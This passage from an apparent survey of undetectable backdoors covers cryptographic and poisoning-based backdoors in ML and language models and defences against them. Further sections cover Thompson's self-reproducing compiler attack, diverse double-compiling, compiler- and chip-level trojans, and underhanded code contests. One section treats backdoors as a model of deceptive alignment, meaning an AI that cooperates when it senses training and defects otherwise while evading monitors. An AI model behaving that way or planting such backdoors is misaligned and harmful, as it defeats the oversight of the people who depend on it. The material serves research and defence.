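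The buyer can instead change how the classifier is used. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such defence, smoothing, which runs the classifier on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. Inputs that are close together then get similar answers, however the classifier was trained. The noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. A trainer who knows the noise level can also design a trigger that requires a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a trainer targeting one particular input can falsify the answers for all the inputs near it, in which case averaging reproduces the false answer.

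### Backdoors in deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the random-feature backdoor's secret key is of little use, since anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They constructed a backdoor that gives its owner a provable advantage and works in networks with many layers. Its owner can make a large change to an input, such as altering every pixel of a picture, that barely affects the network's output, whereas an adversarial example uses a small change to affect the output greatly.

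The network's first layer multiplies an input x, a list of n whole numbers, by a table A of random numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The trainer picks a secret list z, in which every entry is 1 or −1, and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs.

The proof requires the first layer to stay fixed during training, the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers not to magnify or shrink differences too much. Even a test with unlimited time then has an advantage over guessing of at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The authors therefore call the backdoor statistically undetectable, a stronger property than resisting feasible tests. Finding a comparable z without the trainer's help would require solving hard lattice problems.

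In one trial with 10 rows and 100 columns, the secret z gave an output of length 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. The theorem does not cover a backdoor this strong. A test with unlimited time might detect it, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a feasible test could. They also trained a small network on pictures of clothing. Its first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little.

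### Removing backdoors without finding them

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues explain how a buyer could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing germs off your hands without being able to see them, a comparison they credit to Or Zamir.

The method comes from earlier research on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 45 − 80, which gives 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the user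 doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. Suppose the correct rule is y = 3x + 2 and a backdoor falsifies the answer for x = 5. The defender queries the model at x = 1 and x = 3, receives 5 and 11, and extends the straight line to get 17 for x = 5. With many input variables, the defender picks random points on a line through the input of interest, repeats the calculation on other lines and takes the median. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all the allowed inputs, so an attacker who has falsified only a few answers will rarely have falsified the answer at that point.

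The number of queries does not depend on n, the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model would take a number of labelled examples proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on nearly all inputs. With 100 variables, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for polynomials, in which the errors can grow much faster.

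For functions of yes-or-no variables, the defender can sometimes produce an entire clean model. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of certain variables are "yes". If every parity in the true function has a large enough weight, an algorithm can find them all by querying the suspect model. The defender then estimates their weights from fresh, trustworthy data. The algorithm finds the same parities in any suspect model that is accurate enough, so an attacker has almost no influence on the result.

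The theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate. It covers decision trees, which classify an input using a series of questions about it. For trees that use up to seven questions to classify an input with 128 variables, the suspect model must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million. The theorem also assumes that all inputs are equally likely. The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some such assumption about the task is unavoidable. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than having ordinary labelled examples, and the buyer might as well train a new model.

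### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game. The players agree on a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, and then:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
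2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the whole function. The trigger has to be random and come after the choice of f, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. For example, if both functions answer 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 somewhere else. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function with one special input, together with a different input that looked ordinary.

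Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 inside some interval of a line and 0 outside it can produce all four patterns on two points. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A smaller ε helps the defender because it leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

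The defender wins by learning from the suspect function. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs (200,000 if ε is one in a million), records the function's answers and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. The chance that a sample includes any input whose answer the attacker changed is at most about one in five, so most predictions reflect the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

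This method can take exponential time, but it becomes practical for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defending can also be easier than learning, as decision trees show. When all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2^30 follows any particular path of 30 yes-or-no questions, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. An attacker who wants to change the tree's output on very few inputs has to put the change at the end of a long path. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

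If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can compute anything an ordinary program can compute quickly. The obfuscation can hide a change to a circuit even from a defender who has the complete circuit. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers.

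### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

Jacob Hilton and his co-authors studied this game because of deceptive alignment, a danger that involves no attacker. A deceptively aligned AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to behave differently when those signs are missing. In the game, f represents a fully cooperative model, f* represents the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The distribution represents the training data, in which such inputs are rare. Checking each input as it arrives corresponds to monitoring a system in use.

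Christiano and colleagues identify a flaw in the analogy between the game and deceptive alignment. The attacker in the game has to work with a random trigger, but in deceptive alignment the unwanted behaviour arises from the training data and the design of the model, and nothing makes its trigger random. A defender who retrains a model on the suspect model's answers might reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process caused it.

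They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as counting the questions in a decision tree does. If a monitor could recognise the part of a model that detects training, it would not matter how that part arose. But even simple cases can be difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a harmless one on only one input. Yet on random inputs, each of its elementary operations receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looked for unusual activity in individual operations would detect nothing, although rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the exception.

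Unlike the defender in the game, the developers of an AI system have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, the corresponding information would reveal the trigger immediately. No theorem yet shows how much the training record would help with a real model.

### Does the number of possible functions make verification impossible?

In *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2024), the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws the far more sweeping conclusion that nobody can reliably establish that a large language model is safe, and that the most people can hope for is to control it from outside. He argues that a model can learn an effectively unlimited number of functions. However many tests it passes, the results fit countless functions, both harmful and harmless, that diverge later, perhaps when the model is in a position to do harm.

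The difficulty Arvan describes affects all reasoning from past cases to future ones. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", meaning roughly green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions. If this were enough to make language models unverifiable, engineers could not know that a bridge will hold tomorrow either. A defender of Arvan could answer that nobody has a reason to build a bridge that fails on a chosen date, while a language model may respond to signs that someone is testing it. This is a good reason to distrust certain tests, but it depends on facts about language models rather than on the number of possible functions.

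The number of functions a model might have learned doesn't matter when the tests are representative. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails once in 1,000 inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. This calculation assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If the trigger for a hidden behaviour is a future date, or anything else that never occurs in testing, passing any number of tests doesn't show what the model will do when the trigger occurs.

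A model's weights provide evidence beyond test results because they determine one particular function. A function that behaves differently later must have different weights or surrounding code. A proof about a fixed program, such as the one for seL4, covers every possible input and so excludes infinitely many alternatives. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model is safe, or even a complete specification of what "safe" would mean.

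Arvan's argument therefore does not establish that verification is impossible. The 2022 theorem gives a better reason for caution. It shows, under stated assumptions, that the weights of certain models determine whether they have hidden behaviour, but that no feasible inspection can reveal it.

### Large language models

Nobody has proved that white-box undetectable backdoors exist in large language models trained in the ordinary way. The signature construction can in principle be added to any model, so customers who only send queries to an online service cannot rule it out. But with white-box access, a proof must show that the backdoored weights look like honest ones. That was possible for random features because the honest weights in the first layer come from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pre-trained model have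 no such known distribution, and that the effects of a change are harder to follow through many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for modern image classifiers and proves it undetectable in an idealised setting, but only conjectures that it is undetectable in real networks.

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which also let them plant undetectable backdoors in language models. But their proof compares a backdoored model with one that has no backdoor but also contains obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't have. The method is also still too inefficient for practical use.

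An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a rule that determines which inputs are triggers and assumes that it affects training only through the labels of the examples. If training installs the backdoor, the rule has been learned from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples from the same distribution can then learn it too by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install, so the attacker cannot have the one-sided advantage that a signing key provides.

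Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules of the same form. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret was random in a way that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The defender still has to obtain examples of triggers, and a well-hidden trigger may never appear in testing. The theorem also does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, chooses the random numbers or designs poisoned inputs around a secret key. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor by writing a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No theorem shows whether behaviour that arises in training without an attacker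 can become as well hidden as a planted backdoor.

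## Working demonstrations below the source code: compilers and chips

Reviewers examine source code or weights, but computers run machine instructions that other programs produce from them. Someone who controls one of those programs, or the chip that runs the instructions, can add behaviour that no review of the source code would reveal. Researchers have built working examples of both.

A compiler is itself a program, so its source code also has to be translated into a binary. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. This lets them work in a language they know well, and any improvement in the speed of compiled programs also speeds up the compiler. The first version has to be compiled by an existing compiler for another language or translated by hand. Developers then use each version to compile the next, so each later binary of the compiler descends from earlier ones.

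### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used this ancestry to hide a backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains the method in three steps.

He began with programs that print their own source code. They use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to print. An English version is: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following this instruction reproduces it in full. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra code, which it copies along with the rest.

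Thompson then showed that a compiler's binary can contain a fact that is missing from its source code. In the C language, \v stands for the vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. The natural line in the compiler's source translates \v as "\v", but this works only if the existing compiler already has the number. The programmer therefore writes 11 at first, compiles the compiler, installs the new binary and then replaces the 11 in the source with \v. From then on, each binary passes the number to the next even though the source no longer contains it, a process Thompson compared to learning.

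Finally, Thompson combined the two techniques. He changed the compiler to insert code that accepted an extra password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so he added a second one that detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and used the self-reproducing technique to insert both changes into the new binary. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary and restored the original source.

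Let compile(s, X) be the binary that compiler X produces from source s. If s is the clean source of the compiler, ℓ the clean source of the login program and C* the altered compiler, then

compile(s, C*) = C*

compile(ℓ, C*) = a login program that accepts the extra password.

Recompiling everything from clean source therefore preserves the backdoor.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a review of Multics, an early operating system for many simultaneous users. Karger and Schell observed that a backdoor added directly to a binary is invisible in the source but disappears when someone recompiles the program. A compromised compiler can insert the backdoor again each time. Because the Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, a backdoor in it could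 also copy itself into new versions of the compiler. According to Multicians, a website on the history of Multics, the report spent only a few lines on the idea, and nobody discovered a backdoor in the later version of Multics that ran on the 6180 computer. This is weak evidence that none existed, since the attack is designed to leave no trace in the source.

### Running the original code

In March 2023 Thompson said publicly that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked for it and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix system, as he recounts in research!rsc's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox's clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. When he used the altered compiler to compile the clean compiler source, the result was again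 12,918 bytes. He then compiled the login program from its clean source and logged in as administrator with the password "codenih".

The hidden code adds a few lines of text to the program while the compiler is reading it, which is simpler than the changes deep inside the compiler that Cox had expected. It adds nothing if the user asks the compiler to display the program's text, so the display looks normal. Cox wrote a similar backdoor for the modern Go compiler, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

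In the 1970s Thompson let PWB, another group at Bell Labs, copy the altered compiler without telling them what it contained. The group noticed something odd only because the compiler grew whenever it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code added an extra zero byte to a stored text each time. Without the bug, the size would have stayed constant, as it did in Cox's run. The group experimented with the compiler until the self-reproduction broke, which left them with a clean version. In a 2021 message quoted on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson wrote that he was not sure they ever realised what had happened.

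The experiment proves that one skilled programmer can make a backdoor survive recompilation and get it onto colleagues' machines, but it cannot show how many compilers in use contain one. Cox doubts that attackers need anything so elaborate, since most people run binaries without any source code and hardly anyone checks the code they download. The attack is also fragile, because a change to the login program or the compiler can remove the text that the hidden code searches for. An attacker can compensate by including several triggers, but this adds code that somebody might notice.

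### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading a compiler's binary in full is impractical, and switching to another compiler only means trusting that one instead. David A. Wheeler developed a better method from a short suggestion that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second compiler to check the first.

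Compiling the source with both compilers and comparing the results would not work, because two honest compilers normally translate the same program into different instructions. Wheeler's method therefore compiles twice. It involves four files:

- c_A, the compiler binary under test
- s_A, the source code that supposedly corresponds to it
- s_P, the source code of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced c_A
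- c_T, the binary of a separate, trusted compiler

The tester computes

stage1 = compile(s_P, c_T)

stage2 = compile(s_A, stage1)

and checks whether stage2 and c_A are identical, bit for bit.

Many compilers are their own parents, so s_P and s_A are the same. As a toy example, imagine a language with two commands, "copy" and "add", and a compiler whose source, "copy add copy", describes a compiler that translates "copy" as 20 and "add" as 10. The trusted compiler produces code for a different processor and translates the commands as 9 and 7. The altered compiler contains an extra instruction, 66, which inserts another 66 into the output whenever the compiler compiles itself.

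| | Clean compiler | Altered compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Binary under test | 20 10 20 | 20 10 20 66 |
| Binary after compiling its own source | 20 10 20 | 20 10 20 66 |
| Stage 1, from the trusted compiler | 9 7 9 | 9 7 9 |
| Stage 2, from stage 1 | 20 10 20 | 20 10 20 |
| Result | Match | Mismatch |

Both compilers reproduce themselves exactly, so just recompiling them reveals nothing. Stage 1 looks different from both, but it follows the rules in the source code, so it produces what a clean compiler would.

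The proof follows the same steps. If c_T translates s_P correctly, stage 1 behaves as s_P prescribes. If s_P describes a compiler that translates s_A correctly, stage 2 behaves as s_A prescribes, and so does c_A when it is identical to stage 2. Wheeler had an automatic theorem prover derive this result from five explicit assumptions. Another proof, with nine assumptions, shows that a compiler nobody has tampered with will always match. A mismatch therefore means at least one assumption is false, but finding which one can take a lot of work.

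The most important assumptions concern the tools. The trusted compiler, c_T, must support every language feature that s_P uses. The compiler that s_P describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. c_T, the computers and the program that compares the files must contain no trigger that affects the test. c_T can still be slow, lack most other features or even contain a backdoor aimed at other programs. To escape detection, an attacker would have to put the same change into both c_A and c_T. This is difficult because the defender can choose c_T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers or write a private one.

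### The four compilers tested

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used compiler GCC as the trusted one. The resulting files differed, and he traced the differences to two harmless defects in tcc. One made it choose needlessly long versions of some instructions. The other left two bytes unset when it stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space, so the contents of those bytes varied. After he worked around both defects, the files were identical.

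He then tested two small Lisp compilers that the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk had written, one clean and one deliberately corrupted. Only the clean one matched. Comparing the files showed that the corrupted compiler looked for a login program, which no clean compiler needs to do.

The fourth compiler Wheeler tested was GCC, with Intel's compiler as the trusted one. He had hoped to check the GCC binary shipped with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded everything needed to recreate it, so he built GCC 3.0.4 himself and tested that. The test failed at first, partly because GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling everything. After he corrected the procedure, the files matched.

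These tests show that the method works on a large compiler and can detect corruption in at least one small compiler. They also show that innocent mismatches are common and take a lot of work to explain. Nobody else was using the GCC binary that was tested, so the test provides no evidence about the compilers on people's machines at the time.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, but the source code may itself be malicious. If someone had disguised a backdoor in s_A as a typing error, the files would still match and the backdoor would remain. Reviewers also have to read s_P. Suppose an attacker adds malicious code to the source of one compiler version and removes it from the next. The later source is clean, but the earlier binary may have passed the malicious code on to the later binary. If the tester uses the tampered version as s_P, stage 1 passes the code on in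 the same way and the files match. Wheeler's method thus spares reviewers the hopeless task of reading binaries, but they still have the difficult task of reading source code.

### Reproducible builds

Checking a binary by recompiling it requires a reproducible build, which turns the same source into exactly the same bytes every time. Build tools often record the date, the folder or the user's name in their output, which can make it differ between builds. In Cox's experiment, two binaries differed at first because the compiler had stored the names of the source files. Developers remove such differences by, for example, giving every tool the same fixed date and sorting lists that would otherwise come out in random order.

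Reproducible builds protect against someone who tampers with the computer that compiles a program, since other people can compile it on their own machines and compare the results. The Debian project aims to make every package in its Linux distribution reproducible. Wheeler reports that the Yocto project, which helps companies build Linux systems for devices, tests every build automatically, and that users can independently recreate the complete image of Tails, a privacy-focused system. Checking an iPhone app is much harder, because Apple encrypts even free apps. Where exact reproduction is too much work, a tool can check that the builds differ only in ways that should not affect what the program does, such as dates. This test is weaker, because a malicious program could exploit a difference that looks harmless.

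Rebuilding a program checks its binary against the source code it came from, so it cannot expose a backdoor shipped with that source, as with XZ Utils in 2024. The check also works only if someone does it, and Cox estimated in 2023 that almost nobody checks whether the binaries in open-source systems match their source. Software companies interviewed by Simon Butler and colleagues for a 2022 study valued reproducible builds as good engineering but saw no tangible commercial benefit in them.

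### Starting from a small seed

If everyone rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted binary. Developers can avoid this by not letting compilers depend on their own binaries. The Go team builds each version of its compiler with an earlier one, back to version 1.4, which is written in C and so still needs an existing C compiler. Anyone can repeat the whole chain without a Go binary of unknown origin. research!rsc describes how the team used this method to verify the Go compiler in one version of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, without running Ubuntu.

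The bootstrappable builds movement tries to shrink that starting point, or seed, until a person can check it by hand. One project, builder-hex0, starts with a program that does little more than convert typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. From there it builds a simple operating system kernel and then a C compiler. GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Lisp interpreter, is used early in building GNU Guix, a complete operating system.

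Wheeler believes the Mes developers were the first people other than himself to publicly use diverse double-compiling on a real binary. They compiled Mes with three major versions of GCC on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) and got identical files. Wheeler considers this only limited support, because all three tests relied on GCC, the Linux kernel and many of the same libraries. A change present in all the GCC versions could have produced the same match. The developers later repeated the test with tcc, a more independent check, but published few details.

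In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau presented a C toolchain (a compiler and its supporting programs) that starts from the POSIX shell, the standard Unix command interpreter. Several independently written shells exist, so a defender can repeat the process with different ones. By 2026 it was practical to rebuild a working C compiler from a small or widely available starting point, but most software still reached users as binaries that they could not easily check.

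### Compilers for neural networks

A machine-learning compiler turns a trained neural network into instructions optimised for a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, so that it added a backdoor to any clean model it compiled. The added code searches each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The backdoor does not change the training data or the weights, so examining them does not reveal it.

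In a picture, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. In each of the three colour channels, every pixel either has a certain base value or differs from it by one step, which the eye cannot see. The pattern therefore contains 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits, and nobody could find it by trial and error. In a text, the trigger can be the spacing of the word "and". With seven spacings of one to nine words each, there are

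9^7 = 4,782,969 ≈ 2^22

possible patterns. The one that Clifford and colleagues chose does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. Both triggers worked every time, and the backdoor did not reduce the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The text trigger is much weaker than the picture trigger. A tester who knew its general form could try every pattern in about 80 minutes at 1,000 texts a second. The demonstration is strong because the backdoor bypasses many defences, since most of them examine the training data, the weights or the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The compiled binary does contain evidence of the backdoor. When Clifford and colleagues translated one language model's binary back into readable code, they found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Telltale function names helped reveal it, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove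 them.

Clifford and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without random noise added to the input, a defence related to smoothing. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could again design a trigger that survives the noise. They conclude that buyers need to know where every part of the process came from, including the compiler. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* adds the order in which the training program presents its examples, which an attacker can also exploit.

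Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. Compilers reorder calculations to save time, and because computers round numbers, the order can affect the result. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down to 100, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured such differences in three image classifiers and three unmodified compilers. The differences were always smaller than one millionth and never changed the chosen label on 100 ordinary test pictures.

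Chen and colleagues then designed models that amplify these tiny differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four detection methods found nothing suspicious. After compilation, the trigger worked every time in tests with six models and two types of hardware. A buyer who inspects the original model and compiles it with a trustworthy compiler can therefore still end up with a backdoor. Testing the compiled model would examine the version people use, but it could still miss a rare trigger.

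They also examined 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found inputs in 31 of them for which compilation changed the answer. They searched for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny difference could decide between them. Nobody planted this behaviour, so it resembles an accidental vulnerability more than a backdoor. It shows that compilation can change the answers of models in use, but not that anyone has exploited this.

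### Backdoors in chips

All this software runs on a processor. Engineers describe a chip in a specialised programming language, often combining their own work with ready-made blocks from dozens of outside suppliers. Design software converts the description into gates and wires, and a factory called a foundry makes the chip. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* points out that thousands of people may have access to a chip during this process, and that each step gives someone a chance to alter it.

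Hardware backdoors, also called hardware trojans, have triggers and payloads like those in software. One possible trigger is a counter. At a billion steps per second, a 40-bit counter runs out after

2^40 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1,100 seconds,

or about 18 minutes. Engineers test designs in slow simulations, and a typical test covers perhaps 10 million steps, equivalent to a hundredth of a second of normal operation. The counter would never run out during such a test. Another possible trigger is a special 128-bit number that the attacker later sends to the chip.

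A tool called FANCI looks for wires that almost never affect the output. For each pair of wires, it picks, say, 10,000 random settings of the other inputs, switches the first wire on and off in each and counts how often the second one changes. In a circuit that recognises a 128-bit number, switching one input bit matters only if the other 127 are already correct, so the count will almost certainly be zero. FANCI flagged at least one wire of every backdoor in 18 standard test designs. It also flagged some harmless wires, so a person has to examine the results.

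Designers can also prevent triggers from working. They can briefly cut the power to part of a chip at intervals shorter than the tested period, which resets a counter there to zero each time. If the trigger is a special number, they can scramble the input. For example, if a circuit computes squares and its trigger is 5, the chip can multiply 5 by a random number, say 3, and send 15 to the circuit, which returns 225. Dividing by 3² gives the correct answer, 25, and the circuit never receives a 5. This works only for calculations with a suitable mathematical structure.

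These methods produce a trustworthy design, but a chip factory can still manufacture a chip that differs from it. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with a processor modification called A2. The added circuit can be as small as a single gate, and according to Wheeler, one employee at the factory could plant it. It includes a capacitor that collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away. If a program makes the wire switch rapidly enough, the capacitor fills and the circuit changes the bit that records whether the program has administrator rights. FANCI would not find this circuit, because it is not in the design that FANCI analyses.

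A buyer would have to compare the finished chip with the design, which is much harder than comparing two files. Any computer can check whether two files contain the same bytes, but two chips from the same design are never physically identical. Wheeler notes that real chips have small defects, so a sensitive comparison would report many differences that do not matter, while a tolerant one might miss a single extra gate. Testing one chip also proves little about the next, whereas an exact copy of a file is as good as the original.

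The buyer may not even know what the chip should look like. Suppliers of ready-made blocks often keep the exact layout secret, and manufacturers adjust designs without telling the designers. In 2019 researchers in Switzerland and the United States described an X-ray technique that might eventually map an entire chip without destroying it, but the buyer would still need a trustworthy layout to compare the map with.

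Another approach makes it harder for the foundry to choose a target. Gabriel Somlo built a complete Linux computer on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The foundry cannot know which part of the chip will store the administrator bit, although it could still add a switch that disables the whole chip. In 2020 Somlo's computer ran at about 65 million steps per second, compared with several billion for an ordinary processor.

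## Tests of whether reviewers find malicious code

Showing that a binary matches its source code is useful only if somebody would notice malicious code in the source. Contest organisers and researchers have tested whether reviewers notice by hiding flaws in programs that the reviewers could read in full.

### Underhanded code contests

In *The Obfuscated V contest*, held in 2004, Daniel Horn invited programmers to write a vote counter that looked honest but favoured one candidate. The program received a string of letters, such as K for Kerry and B for Bush, and printed the totals. It could miscount every time or count correctly until 2 November, the date of that year's US presidential election. Judges read the entries and then ran the ones that looked most correct.

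One of the two winners, Michał Zalewski, used a macro, a named piece of text that the compiler pastes into a C program wherever the name appears. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) explains that the program used a variable t to mark the candidate who should receive the next vote. About one time in ten, the macro created a second variable t, which marked the first candidate on the list. The new t hid the old one inside the pasted text, so the vote went to the wrong candidate.

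On a cryptography mailing list in 2008, one programmer recalled completely missing the flaw in the winning program despite knowing there was one. Another needed about half an hour of intense reading to spot Zalewski's trick, and thought it would have gone unnoticed without the warning.

Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran the Underhanded C Contest from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, with a new task each time. Entrants earned more points for short, readable programs and for backdoors that could pass for honest mistakes once someone found them.

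The developers of Solidity, a language for programs that manage assets on a blockchain, hold a similar contest, partly to find weaknesses in the language. According to Solidity (2024), the judges receive the entries without the entrants' names, and entrants explain the hidden flaw in a separate file so that the judges can first read the code without help.

Solidity (2020) reports that the contest drew 16 valid entries in 2020. Robert Forster's winning program let an owner replace part of the software one month after announcing the change. A comment in the code contained invisible characters that reverse the direction of text, so an editor displayed the code next to it in a different order from the one the compiler read. The day and the month were swapped without anyone noticing, and the owner could make the replacement much earlier than users expected.

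Jaime Iglesias, who came second, used a misleading comment. His program was supposed to let an administrator make changes only after the owner had agreed. It recorded the owner's consent at a storage location identified by a 64-digit number, which the comment falsely described as the result of a standard calculation. The location held the token balance of an account the administrator knew about, so the administrator could send tokens to that account and make the program record a consent the owner had never given. A reviewer would have had to repeat the calculation to notice this.

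Comments can also make reviewers less attentive. Wheeler quotes the organiser of a 2015 JavaScript contest, who found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. Several entrants added links to a well-known programming forum, which made strange code look like a familiar workaround.

These contests show that short, tidy programs can hide malicious behaviour from experienced readers. They can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss it, because the judges know that every entry is malicious and the best-known entries are the ones they picked for cleverness.

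### A detector that accepts fake warheads

The 2015 Underhanded C task was based on a problem in nuclear disarmament. Two countries agree to destroy warheads, and each wants to be sure the other isn't handing over fakes. A gamma-ray measurement would show whether a warhead is real, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries agree to use a program that compares the measurement with a reference pattern and answers only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison that generally worked properly but allowed the country being inspected to pass off a fake as real.

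*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick. A calculation such as 0 ÷ 0 produces a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether this value is smaller than another comes out false. A program that rejects an object only if its similarity score is below a threshold will therefore accept the object if the host country can make the score "not a number". Few of these entries did well, partly because C programmers tend to notice a division with no check for zero.

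Other entrants chose a trigger that was not part of the measurement. Stephen Oman's program divided each reading by the duration of the scan. If someone set the computer's clock back during the scan, the duration and the readings became negative, and the test always passed.

The winner, Linus Åkesson, needed only 66 lines in three files (Åkesson, 2015). His flaw was that two parts of the program used different sizes for the same type of number. Computers usually store a number with a fractional part in either 8 bytes or 4. One file defined the type "float_t" as an 8-byte number, and the main part of the program used this definition. No single line was wrong, but the file with the comparison function was missing the line that would include the definition. In that file, "float_t" therefore had its meaning from C's standard mathematics library, which on many computers is a 4-byte number. As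 a result, the function treated each 8-byte number as two separate numbers.

This had two effects. The function read the right quantity of numbers at half the proper size, so it only reached the middle of the measurement and ignored the rest. It also distorted the values it did read. For whole numbers below about a million, the second half of the 8 bytes contains only zeros. The first half, read as a 4-byte number, is a heavily compressed version of the original. If x = (1 + f) × 2^e, where e is a whole number and f is between 0 and 1, the function reads it as

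s(x) = 2^⌊(e + 7)/8⌋ × (1 + (((e + 7) mod 8) + f)/8).

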